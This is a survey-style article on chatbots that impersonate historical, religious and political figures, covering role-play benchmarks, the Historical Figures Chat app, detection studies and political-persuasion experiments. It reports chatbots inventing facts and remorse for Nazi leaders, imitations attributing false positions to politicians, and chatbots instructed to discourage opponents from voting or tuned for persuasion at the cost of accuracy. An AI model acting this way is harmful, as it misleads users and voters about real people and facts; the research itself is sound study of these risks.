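Newer models still answer questions they ought to decline. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 40 real and fictional characters from Britain, America, Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia. They asked each model, in role, whether the character had heard of a later invention or of someone from another world or period. Separately, they asked a factual multiple-choice question about the same thing, where the correct choice was that the character couldn't answer.

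| Model | Recognised that the character wouldn't know | Declined the factual question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.8% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6% | 59.5% |

Five of the six models nearly always correctly identified the limits of the character's knowledge, but often answered questions beyond those limits anyway. They may do better in conversation, where a user's question doesn't come with four tempting answers. The models were also asked the two questions in separate sessions, so none contradicted itself within a single conversation. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which already have successors, did better than GPT-4o, which suggests that the problem is shrinking.

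People who lived and died raise the same problem. Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Incongruence*, had models play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993 and asked them about American presidents. On questions about presidents who took office after the figure's death, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 9.6% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 18.7%. Llama often declined and answered in the same breath. Its Marie Curie said that she didn't know the 46th president, asked her husband, and reported that it was Joe Biden. (Pierre Curie died in 1906.)

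Bai and colleagues acknowledge that some users may want this. A pupil who asks a chatbot playing Curie about modern radiotherapy would learn little from a refusal. But playing a role also made some models less accurate on facts they otherwise got right. Llama named presidents without error when it had no role, but only 92% of the answers it gave in character were correct.

Other benchmarks score a whole performance, usually with a second language model as judge. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), GPT-5.4 kept its persona most consistently over a long session, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best overall score because it handled emotion, pacing and memory better. Claude Opus 4.8, a larger model, scored well below both. Such rankings depend on which model is the judge. In *EvolvingWorld* (2026), a test with characters from literature, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95 out of 100 with another Claude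 model as judge, 88 with a GPT model and 84 with a Gemini model. The Claude judge may favour other Claude models, or it may give higher scores in general. Either way, a difference of a few points on such a benchmark is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

### The apologetic Nazis

In January 2023 Sidhant Chadda, a software engineer at Amazon, released Historical Figures Chat, an iPhone app that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to imitate about 20,000 people. According to Mezha.Media, he told reporters that he had chosen the figures by how popular they were in their lifetimes. Users could talk to Joseph Goebbels for free and to Adolf Hitler for about $16.

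Users soon asked the app's versions of leading Nazis about their crimes. According to The Washington Post's *AI Chatbot Mimics Anyone in History*, the Heinrich Himmler chatbot replied that his actions had gone further than he intended and that he had "come to regret the terrible acts" committed under his command. The historical record supports neither claim. In October 1943 Himmler told SS officers at Posen that the extermination of the Jews was a glorious page in their history, and he killed himself in British custody in May 1945 without recanting.

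The app also gave inconsistent answers, so a user's impression of a figure depended on which reply it produced. The Jerusalem Post described other conversations in which the Himmler and Goebbels chatbots denied any part in the Holocaust, and one from NBC News in which the Hitler chatbot called the killing of the Jews both a terrible mistake and necessary.

An app's Henry Ford chatbot expressed regret that matches a public apology Ford put his name to, but probably misrepresents what he thought. When Zane Cooper, a doctoral researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, asked it about Ford's antisemitism, it answered that the articles Ford had published were wrong and that he deeply regretted them, as The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis* (2023) reports. Ford issued the apology in 1927, while he was facing a libel suit. Someone else drafted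 it, and in 1938 he accepted a medal from Hitler's government. A good history lesson would focus on the difference between what Ford said publicly and what he probably thought, which the chatbot's answer conceals.

Cooper also found that a leading question could make the app invent details. He asked its version of Fred Trump, the property developer and father of Donald, about playing beer pong with Senator Joe McCarthy, and it described the game. This is the same mistake as in the Anakin and Spock example, but with real people. A *Star Wars* fan will notice that Spock doesn't belong, but a pupil who has just read about McCarthy in a textbook may not know whether he knew Fred Trump.

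### Why a chatbot might make Himmler sorry

Safety training, the part of a model's later training in which hateful replies get low ratings, is a likely explanation. An accurate portrayal of Himmler would defend genocide, and that reply would be rated very low. The model can instead refuse, or condemn the Holocaust as an assistant would. If it condemns the Holocaust while speaking as Himmler, it condemns his acts in the first person, which reads as remorse. The Forward reports that when a Reddit user pointed out that GPT-3 flagged controversial content, Chadda accepted that this was a limitation of the app.

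Nobody has tested this explanation on the app itself. Another possibility is that most of the text about Himmler in a model's training data comes from people who abhor him, and some of their judgement shows up in the answers it gives as him. Safety training also doesn't obviously explain the denials, which resemble what surviving Nazi leaders said at their trials.

The best related evidence comes from fiction. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had 18 leading models and model settings play 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another model listed every lapse in character and graded its severity from 1 to 5. The score was

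S = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*Dₘ* + 0.15*T*

where *D* is the sum of the grades, *Dₘ* is the worst single grade and *T* is the number of turns the character speaks, a small allowance for longer scenes. A character with ten turns and two lapses, graded 4 and 2, would score 5 − 3 − 0.4 + 1.5, or 3.1.

Models averaged 3.21 when playing moral paragons such as Jean Valjean, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. They lost the most points on villains who were hypocritical, deceitful or selfish, which are traits that developers train assistants to avoid. A model's general popularity with users was a poor guide to how well it played villains. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, was near the top of a general chatbot ranking but came 16th out of 18 at playing villains.

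Yi and colleagues blame safety training, and the pattern fits that explanation. But they compared models from different companies, which differ in many other ways, rather than one model before and after safety training. Their example also differs from the Himmler case. Given a scene between two scheming fantasy rulers, Claude Opus 4.1 had them insult and threaten each other openly, which replaced their cunning with bad temper but added no remorse. Scores also dropped most between flawed heroes and selfish characters, who are still far from outright evil, so a filter against atrocities can't be the whole cause.

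Without safety training, a chatbot that imitated Himmler faithfully would give schoolchildren fluent arguments for genocide, adapted to their questions. There may be no good first-person chatbot for such figures, and a teacher would do better with quotations and a historian's commentary.

### Sixty-four instructions for Hedy Lamarr

Safety training can also make chatbots oversimplify victims and bystanders. In the summer of 2024, a doctoral researcher who had worked in German history museums built a chatbot of Hedy Lamarr, the Austrian-born film star who co-invented a method of hopping between radio frequencies. The chatbot used GPT-4o mini, a small model, and ran for 25 days at an exhibition in Bergen, Norway. Its conversations with visitors were set in a Hollywood café in 1951.

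The maker wrote 64 instructions covering Lamarr's life, her inventions and her manner of speaking. One included the fact that Lamarr's parents had opposed her first marriage because her husband, the arms manufacturer Friedrich Mandl, had connections to Mussolini and Hitler. In conversation, the chatbot reduced this to "a difficult marriage". It left out Nazism, antisemitism and Lamarr's Jewish family unless a visitor asked very precisely. When asked about her heritage, it made a remark about culture and resilience. It also listed *Ecstasy* among her films of the 1940s, although the instructions gave the correct date, 1933.

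Visitors who were new to chatbots liked the Lamarr chatbot. Its maker found it hollow, and came to see its 64 instructions as an interpretation of Lamarr that visitors couldn't inspect. When someone asked what Lamarr thought of people simulating her voice without consent, the chatbot called it a violation of personal rights. Lamarr might well have said the same, but the model would give that answer on behalf of almost anyone.

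This was one prototype with no archive to draw on, so it can't show how well a larger model with Lamarr's letters and interviews would do. Better sources would not fully solve the problem, because she disowned her ghostwritten autobiography. A retrieval system that quoted from it would give users words published under her name that might not reflect her thoughts at all.

### What pupils might learn

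The case for such chatbots predates the models that now run them. The American Alliance of Museums' *AI and the Future of History* (2017) described simulated historical figures, built from published writings, archives and oral histories, that would talk with museum visitors and anyone with a smartphone. A pupil who would never read a historical figure's letters might still question a chatbot version of that figure. Chadda, too, thought his app would be useful in education. Sal Khan, whose Khan Academy offers pupils conversations with historical figures, argues that an imperfect tool is better than none.

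Besides factual errors, historians object to how chatbots present history. Ekaterina Babintseva, a historian of technology at Purdue University, told Popular Science in *‘Historical’ AI chatbots aren’t just inaccurate—they are dangerous* that ChatGPT hides where its knowledge comes from, and that history consists of competing accounts, while a chatbot gives only one. With a footnote, readers can check the source and dispute the claim. A pupil has little reason to look for a footnote when a chatbot speaks as Benjamin Franklin, because Franklin himself appears to be the source.

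Some designs partly address this objection. *Lighthouse* (2026), which presents a chatbot for exploring civil rights archives, expects history instructors to reject any chatbot as the main interpreter of the documents, and to give students the documents so they can judge the chatbot's answers against the originals. Its strongest argument for the tool is that archive search systems are hard to use and a chatbot can help a beginner find the right letter, but this applies equally to a chatbot that speaks as a librarian. *Conversational Interaction with Historical Figures* describes a system that retrieves content from a text collection. Its makers used the system to prompt discussion with four academic experts, and the paper recommends telling users plainly what such a system does.

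Controlled studies of what students learn from these chatbots, or wrongly come to believe, are hard to find. Most existing work examines the answers instead. Education Week (2023) questioned a chatbot of Barack Obama about Race to the Top, his school funding programme, and concluded that such characters were good for teaching about AI but poor for finding accurate information. Werner (2026), in *AI’s Personas and Historical Knowledge*, put five questions from a Polish school textbook to four AI systems, two of which could consult the textbook. None of the systems imitated a historical figure, and no pupils took part. Werner found that an answer could look well grounded and tell a coherent story but depend on one wrong fact, the kind of error that pupils are least able to spot.

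A useful experiment would randomly assign classes to talk with a chatbot of, say, Henry Ford or to read the same material on paper. A few weeks later, researchers would test what pupils remembered and whether they believed specific false claims the chatbot had made. The museums' case depends on what pupils remember and the historians' on whether pupils believe the false claims, and a chatbot could easily do well on one measure and badly on the other.

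### Speaking as Jesus

Every measure of fidelity is hard to apply to chatbots that speak as religious figures. Word&Way's *New AI App Lets Users ‘Text With’ Jesus and Other Biblical Figures* describes an app in which ChatGPT impersonates Jesus, the apostles, the prophets, Ruth, Job and others by text message. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) mentions a chatbot Jesus that takes confessions. People may ask such a chatbot for answers they intend to act on.

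Even Jesus's style of speech is uncertain. He probably taught in Aramaic, the Gospels are in Greek, and the phrasing that English speakers associate with him comes from translators. The facts of his life are also disputed. Most Muslims, who revere him as a prophet, believe he did not die on the cross, so a chatbot that describes the crucifixion as the New Testament does would contradict the Quran.

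Suppose a divorced woman asks a Jesus chatbot whether she may remarry. In Mark's Gospel, Jesus says that anyone who divorces and remarries commits adultery, but in Matthew's he makes an exception for sexual immorality. The Catholic Church doesn't permit remarriage while the first spouse is alive, unless it has found the first marriage invalid. Orthodox churches may allow it as a concession, and many Protestant churches allow it more freely. Each can cite scripture, but they would disagree about which answer is correct.

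The chatbot could accurately say that Christians disagree, but it would then sound like a lecturer in comparative religion rather than Jesus as the Gospels portray him. To stay in character, it has to choose one view, and that choice will come from whichever passages and commentaries influenced it most in training, or from a developer whose church the woman doesn't know.

People differ over what would count as evidence of Jesus's view on questions that scripture never raises, such as IVF. A historian would reason from first-century Judaism. A Catholic might look to the teaching of the Church, and an evangelical might pray, believing that Jesus is alive and can answer. To that evangelical, Jesus can still be consulted in a way that Darwin can't, so a program that replies in Jesus's name is an impostor, however accurately it reflects scripture.

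## Can people tell the imitation from the real person?

Most people can't reliably tell an imitation from the real person by reading a single written answer, at least when nobody has warned them that a machine may have written it. People who know the figure's work well and are looking for a fake do better, but they still make many mistakes. The largest test with public figures used *Question Time*, a BBC programme on which politicians and other guests answer questions from an audience.

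### Two answers to every question

*LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2026) uses 520 answers that 112 guests gave in episodes from 2020 and 2021. About half the guests were politicians, and the rest included journalists, business people, doctors and writers. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in late 2023, impersonate each guest and answer the same questions.

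In the system prompt, the researchers described the model as an expert at mimicking people in debates and instructed it to reply in about 200 words, in a conversational tone, without introducing itself or naming the person. A second message supplied the question and the first paragraph of the guest's Wikipedia article. The model received no speeches, sample answers or instructions about which opinion to express. They checked every reply for slips, such as a mention of being an AI, and found none.

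In June 2024, shortly before a general election, a representative sample of 948 British adults rated the answers. They believed that everything they read came from the programme. The researchers divided them at random into three groups:

- One group saw a question, the speaker's name and a single answer, either real or imitated, and rated how authentic, coherent and relevant it was.
- Another group saw the real answer and the imitation side by side and compared them on the same three qualities.
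- The last group saw a single answer with the speaker's short biography and rated whether the answer came from that speaker. Some of these participants saw a real answer under the name and biography of a different guest.

The answers with wrong names served as a control. Participants rated them lower than the others, so they were using some idea of what each speaker would say, not simply believing whatever the survey showed them. But all three groups rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers.

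| Comparison (the first kind of answer scored higher each time) | *r*, published paper | Cohen's *d*, preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation and real answer, shown singly | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Imitation and real answer, side by side | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Imitation and real answer, with biography | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Real answer under the right name and under a wrong one | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Imitation and real answer under a wrong name | 0.59 | 0.71 |

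The *d* values come from the preprint, *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024). Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread. It can be converted into the chance that a randomly chosen imitation scored higher than a randomly chosen real answer:

P(imitation scores higher) = Φ(*d* / √2)

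Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The formula assumes that both sets of ratings follow bell curves of the same width. For answers shown one at a time, it gives Φ(0.47), or about 68%. A result of 50% would mean no difference.

The same formula gives 56% for the side-by-side ratings, but it doesn't quite fit, because those participants gave each pair one comparative score instead of two separate ratings. Here *d* measures how far the average score was from "both equally authentic", so the chance that a participant rated the imitation as more authentic is Φ(0.22), or about 59%. Both figures are approximate, because the ratings used five steps and allowed ties.

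The published paper replaced *d* with *r*, a measure that doesn't require data to follow a bell curve. The calculation leaves out ties, ranks the remaining pairs by the gap between the two ratings, and adds up the ranks separately for pairs where the imitation was rated higher and pairs where the real answer was. The value of *r* is the imitations' share of the total minus the real answers' share. An *r* of 0.55 means a split of about 78 to 22 in favour of the imitations, and 0.28 means 64 to 36.

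The wording of the questions may explain part of the gap between the groups. According to the preprint, participants who saw single answers rated the statement "The response to the question is authentic", and some may have taken "authentic" to mean "sincere". Those who saw biographies rated whether the response "came from the speaker described above", which tests attribution more directly, and the imitations' advantage in that group was small. The safest conclusion is that people found the imitations at least as believable as the real answers, and perhaps slightly more so.

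### When the imitation has a different opinion

Imitations mainly harm readers' beliefs about the speaker when they are inaccurate. Participants in the side-by-side group judged that about half the imitations differed in content from what the guest had said, and that only about a third were similar. Whether the content matched made hardly any difference to how authentic an imitation seemed. The correlation was −0.16, so if anything, imitations seemed slightly more authentic when they departed from what the guest had said.

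Two answers can differ in content without expressing different opinions, so Herbold and colleagues read 50 of the 255 pairs that participants had judged different. In 21 pairs, both answers addressed the question without disagreeing. In 16, only one answer addressed it. In the remaining 13 pairs, or 26%, the model and the guest took different positions.

The researchers estimate from this that about 13% of all the imitations gave the guest a position that differed from the one they expressed on air. With a sample of only 50, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 8% to 19%. The estimate also assumes that participants missed no disagreements in the other pairs.

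If the fake senator described earlier had appeared in this study, the renter would have had little reason to doubt that the senator supported a tax on vacant homes. Annette Hautli-Janisz, one of the researchers, told the University of Passau that the result is troubling because someone could use such answers to misinform people about a speaker's views.

A less obvious problem arises when the chatbot answers a question that the real person avoided. In 14 of the 16 pairs in which one side avoided the question, that side was the guest. A politician may avoid a question because her party hasn't settled its policy, or because any answer would lose votes. A chatbot that answers plainly in her name attributes to her a position she has chosen not to take, and voters may like her better as a result.

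The experiment didn't test deliberate forgery, because it let the model generate its own position, whereas a forger would specify one. Readers might not believe a speech in favour of lower taxes on the rich if it were attributed to a well-known socialist, however well it was written. The wrong-name control suggests that readers notice some mismatches. But those answers came from somebody else entirely, and a competent forger would change only one of a politician's known views, which may be harder to notice.

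### Live speech and prepared text

The comparison favoured the model because the guests were speaking without a script, in front of cameras and an audience, while the model produced a tidy written paragraph. Herbold told 404 Media that the setting was "a bit unfair" and that the team had expected the model to seem more coherent. The imitations' lead was much larger for coherence and relevance, with *r* between 0.79 and 0.87 in the two groups that rated these qualities.

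Readers may also have taken clarity as a sign that an answer was genuine. A fairer test would compare the imitations with newspaper columns or prepared statements by the same people. The researchers found that neither the length of the answers nor spelling errors explained the result.

Participants also had no reason to suspect a machine. This is realistic for someone who comes across a quotation on social media, but less so for someone who opens an app and chooses a politician to talk to. Of the 248 people who left a comment afterwards, seven said the answers were so coherent that they had begun to suspect AI. The study can't show how many participants would have picked out the imitations if asked to look for them.

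As few as two people rated each answer in each condition, and they agreed only modestly. The highest Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency on which 1 is perfect, was 0.55. Two raters rarely took opposite views of whether an answer was authentic, but one might choose "neutral" where the other chose "agree". Averages over 520 answers can still be reliable when single ratings aren't, but the data are much too limited to establish which politicians are easiest to imitate.

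Knowing the guest didn't obviously help. Ratings from participants who said they were familiar with the guest were spread almost the same way as those from the full sample. None of the differences in this smaller group was statistically significant, including the one between right and wrong names, so it provides little evidence either way.

GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and its successors write better, so the result probably understates what a forger could do today. But it may overstate how convincing a chatbot would be in conversation, because participants read one polished answer to one question and couldn't ask a follow-up. In a long conversation, a chatbot may drift out of character or contradict itself. The researchers also didn't ask whether anyone's political opinions had changed, so a high authenticity rating doesn't mean the answer persuaded anybody.

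### Clues in the wording

The imitations had a recognisable style, but participants didn't use it to tell them from the real guests. The guests often used phrases like "I think", which the model rarely did. The model used a wider vocabulary and more abstract nouns made from verbs, such as "implementation" from "implement". It also repeated the words of the question, quite often all of them, which the guests almost never did.

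Software can pick up such patterns. An existing detector, which other researchers built to recognise ChatGPT's writing, correctly classified 89% of the answers as real or imitated. Herbold and colleagues suggest that websites could use such a detector to find undisclosed imitations, but warn that more sophisticated methods may fool it.

That accuracy would be too low for a website where most quotations are genuine. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 political quotations are imitations, and that the detector correctly classifies 89% of each kind. It would flag 89 of the imitations, but also 1,089 of the 9,900 real quotations, so about 92% of the quotations it flagged would be genuine.

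The researchers also asked participants what they thought of AI in public debate. More than 85% said that anyone who uses it should say so and disclose what data the system was developed on. About a third favoured regulation, a third opposed it and a third were undecided. After the researchers revealed which answers a machine had written, over 90% kept their opinions. Those who changed their minds tended to admit that they knew less about AI than they had thought. They also became more supportive of its use in debates and more convinced that it needed regulation.

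### Picking out Daniel Dennett

An earlier experiment tested people who knew the imitated figure's work in depth and knew that most of the answers came from a machine. Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser, in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher known for his writing on consciousness. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and had the model answer each one four times, without selecting the best replies. Participants saw all five answers to each question and tried to pick out Dennett's, which they would do 20% of the time by guessing.

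The 25 experts on Dennett's work chose correctly 51% of the time, well above chance but far below the 80% the researchers had predicted. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's own. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did almost as well, at 48%. The 98 ordinary participants scored close to chance, though they had a different task. They had to pick the answer that came from a human philosopher, which didn't require knowing anything about Dennett.

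Knowledge therefore helped, which the *Question Time* study couldn't establish. The two results are compatible, because seeing a politician on television is very different from reading a philosopher's books for years, and the Dennett experts knew that four of the five answers were fake. They still chose a fake about half the time. The model was also far weaker than today's, so experts might do worse against a current one. But few politicians have published as much careful prose as Dennett, and a model trained on less might imitate them less well.

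### Friends in a live chat

In conversation, a person can test whoever they are talking to by changing the subject or making a joke. Researchers have tried this with imitations of private individuals, using their friends as judges.

In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) had 114 people hold three-minute text chats with either someone they knew or a program imitating that person. Each chat started from a prompt, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Participants, who knew the purpose of the study, then rated how likely it was that they had been talking to a human.

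| Who was answering | Share of chats in which the participant chose "human" |
|---|---|
| The real person | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on all the person's messages, with a memory system | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 500 examples, with a memory system | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with a memory system | 25% |
| GPT-4o, prompted, with a memory system | 5% |

The memory system summarised years of the person's messages and retrieved what seemed relevant. Fine-tuning mattered more than the model's general ability, since Llama 3.1 8B was by far the smallest and least capable of the three. Training it cost less than $5. The prompted models were recognisable as imitations because their messages were too polished and enthusiastic. The fine-tuned ones sounded more like the person but sometimes changed topic for no apparent reason, perhaps because real messages often respond to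 events outside the chat.

Participants mistook their own friends for machines in 29% of chats. People watching for imitations catch more of them but also reject some genuine messages, so the programs' scores mean little without the figure for real people.

In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), a judge talks with a real person and an impostor in the same chat for up to ten minutes. They discuss an imaginary problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the judge then decides which is which. When the impostor was human, friends of the real person chose correctly in 17 of 30 rounds, no better than the researchers would expect from guessing.

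They then built an imitation of one of the paper's authors using Gemini 1.5 Pro. They gave it his personality test, a description of his writing style, a 2,400-word autobiography and passages retrieved from an archive of 434,085 messages. Twenty of his friends took part without knowing that one player was an AI. When the program competed with a friend who was pretending to be the author, the judges chose the program in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the author himself, they chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds.

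Neither result differs reliably from a coin flip, so the experiment doesn't show that the program beats a human impostor or that it loses to the real man. When asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, six of the 20 said they had suspected it. Several noticed that the program overdid the author's habits, using too many emojis and repeating the same opening phrase. One had called the supposed author incompetent to see what would happen, and grew suspicious when he didn't argue back.

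Strangers are easier to fool than acquaintances of the person being imitated. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) had people choose the most plausible reply from a set of real and generated ones. Strangers chose some of the generated replies at least as often as the real ones, while acquaintances chose the real ones most often. The study had only five strangers and seven acquaintances, so it is very weak evidence, but its result agrees with the Dennett experiment.

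None of these live tests imitated a public figure. Most voters have never exchanged a message with their senator, and in this respect they are more like the strangers in these tests than the friends. They have a rough idea of her opinions and manner, but they have no shared experiences to ask her about. In the study by Wellyanto and colleagues, one friend recognised the real author by asking about a trip they had taken together to New Orleans. A live chatbot of a senator would therefore probably fool her constituents more easily than these programs fooled friends, if nothing in the app revealed that it was a chatbot.

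### Cloned voices

A voice gives listeners another reason to believe they are hearing the real person. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified AI-generated voices as such only about 60% of the time. These are separate judgements, because a clone can sound human but not resemble the person it imitates.

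*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) tested whether voice clones of 100 American celebrities sound like the right person. Its 1,290 listeners heard pairs of recordings and judged whether the speaker was the same, making 124,876 judgements in total.

| Second recording | Listeners who heard the same speaker |
|---|---|
| The same person, from a different recording | 69% |
| A clone of the same person | 59% |
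| A different person | 26% |
| A clone of a different person | 27% |

The 59% for clones is only 10 percentage points below the 69% for two genuine recordings of the same person. Those genuine recordings scored 43 points above recordings of two different people, and clones scored 32 points above them. By that measure, the clones kept about three-quarters of what makes a voice recognisable to these listeners. The 59% is well below the 80% in the earlier study, but the two studies used different recordings and tests.

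The speakers in *VIPBench* were celebrities, but listeners failed to name the first speaker in 78% of trials, so the results mostly show how people judge voices they don't recognise. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that people remember the voices of partners and friends well, and may reject a clone that convinces a stranger. Listeners who hear a prime minister on the news every evening probably know that voice better than a stranger's but less well than a friend's.

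*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large experiment in English and Mandarin in which listeners spotted about 73% of fake recordings, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), participants listened to 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls and did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones. They relied on pauses, hesitations and emotion, which current software can imitate, and they often mistook real people for AI. A politician whose voice is easy to fake may therefore also find it harder to convince people that a genuine recording is hers.

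## How far can a conversation with any chatbot change political beliefs?

In experiments, a few minutes of argument with a chatbot moved people's stated preferences by a few points on a 100-point scale in an American presidential race, and by around ten points on many policy questions. The chatbots argued for a candidate or a policy but never spoke as the candidate, so the results show the effect of argument without an imitated figure's name or manner. To find out whether speaking as a senator makes a chatbot more persuasive, a researcher would have to compare it with a chatbot that makes the same case without imitating anyone.

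### Three elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with chatbots before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. The American participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They also picked the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them and wrote a few lines about it. The researchers gave these answers to a chatbot instructed to argue politely and factually for one of the two candidates, chosen at random. After three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes, participants rated their preference again. The Canadian and Polish experiments had a similar design.

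The main result is the difference between people who talked to one candidate's chatbot and people who talked to the other's. In Canada and Poland, some participants talked to a version that had to argue without facts.

| Election | Participants | Gap, standard chatbots | Gap, chatbots without facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points | not tested |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
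| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |

Each gap combines two movements in opposite directions. The standard chatbots moved Canadians 4.6 points towards Mark Carney or 5.2 towards Pierre Poilievre, and Poles about 5.2 points towards either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki, depending on which candidate the chatbot supported. These averages include people who already supported that candidate and so could not move much further. Opponents moved more, by about 10 points in both countries, according to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, a Cornell University article (Waldron, 2026). The article also reports that in the United States, chatbots discussing policy moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris and likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The American gap was about twice as large in conversations about policy as in those about the candidates' personal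 qualities.

Someone who moves from 100 to 97 on such a scale will still vote the same way, so the researchers also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. The pro-Harris chatbot raised the share choosing Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4. Political advertising usually changes vote choice by less than one point, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). The American chatbots also had instructions to encourage their candidate's supporters to vote and to discourage opponents from voting. Supporters became slightly more likely to say they would vote, but the attempts to discourage opponents had no measurable effect.

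Lin and colleagues suggest that the American effect was smaller because people had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris. Their fourth experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, fits this explanation. Among 193 people without strong views, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for the measure were 23 points more supportive afterwards than those who talked to one arguing against it. Strong opponents who talked to the chatbot arguing for the measure were 15 points more supportive than a control group whose chatbot had argued that cats are better than dogs, though that comparison included only 99 people. A tax on vacant homes is more like this ballot measure than a choice between Trump and Harris, so the arguments alone could substantially change the view of the renter who talks to the false senator.

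How long the change lasts is less certain than news coverage suggests. More than a month later, 84% of the American participants answered the questions again. For each point a person had moved during the conversation, about a third of a point remained. This estimate compares people who moved a lot with people who moved little, and participants were not randomly assigned to those groups. When the researchers directly compared people who had talked to opposing chatbots, the remaining gap in candidate preference was about a quarter of the original and could have been due to chance.

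### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The largest study of the question is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults held about 91,000 conversations with 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

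The average version of the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the control group. This effect is larger than in Canada or Poland, where the ten-point gap was between two chatbots that moved opinion in opposite directions. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a single 200-word argument by the same model, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive.

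The researchers then varied the model, its training and its instructions to see which changes mattered.

| Change | Added persuasion |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size as the old one | 3.5 points |
| Selecting the most promising of several replies (open models) | 2.3 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 points |
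| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This raised the effect of the small open model Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat the older GPT-4o, a far larger model. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without the cooperation of a leading AI company or the safeguards it might add.

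Tailoring arguments to each person added very little to chatbots' persuasiveness, although many people worry about it. In the Polish experiment, Lin and colleagues told some chatbots to ignore the participant's concerns and give generic arguments, and this made no measurable difference. Techniques from political psychology were also less effective than hoped. In Britain, chatbots that used moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values, were less persuasive than chatbots simply told to be as persuasive as possible.

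### Many claims on request

Hackenburg and colleagues think that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying a lot of relevant information. They counted the checkable claims in each conversation, such as a statistic or a description of what a law does. When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

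*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the top performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive on social and political issues. Part of the reason may be that a chatbot can produce, say, two dozen figures about housing, where a canvasser might remember three or four, and can choose the ones that answer the objection a renter has just typed.

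The number of claims was never randomised on its own, so part of its apparent effect could come from something that accompanies it, such as longer or more attentive replies. The Canadian and Polish experiments provide a more direct test, because some of their chatbots had to argue without facts. Those chatbots had less than half the effect of the ones that could use facts. The one that argued for Nawrocki without facts had no significant effect overall, and Nawrocki's own supporters moved 3.3 points towards his opponent. Part of that movement may be a statistical artefact, because people who start near the end of a scale tend to score closer to the middle when they are measured again.

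But the instructions for this test banned rationality, critical thinking and any form of reasoned persuasion, as well as facts. One of the chatbots compared Carney to a ship's captain in rough water and to a skilled gardener. A referee called the prompt "extremely lobotomizing" in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025). The experiment shows that chatbots persuade much better with facts and reasoning than with metaphors, but it can't separate the effect of facts from the effect of a good argument. A chatbot speaking as a philosopher, for example, might make a good argument without any statistics.

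### More persuasive and less accurate

The same changes that made chatbots more persuasive often made them less accurate. Across the British experiments, a language model with web search rated 81% of the claims accurate, and its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The newer version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older one.

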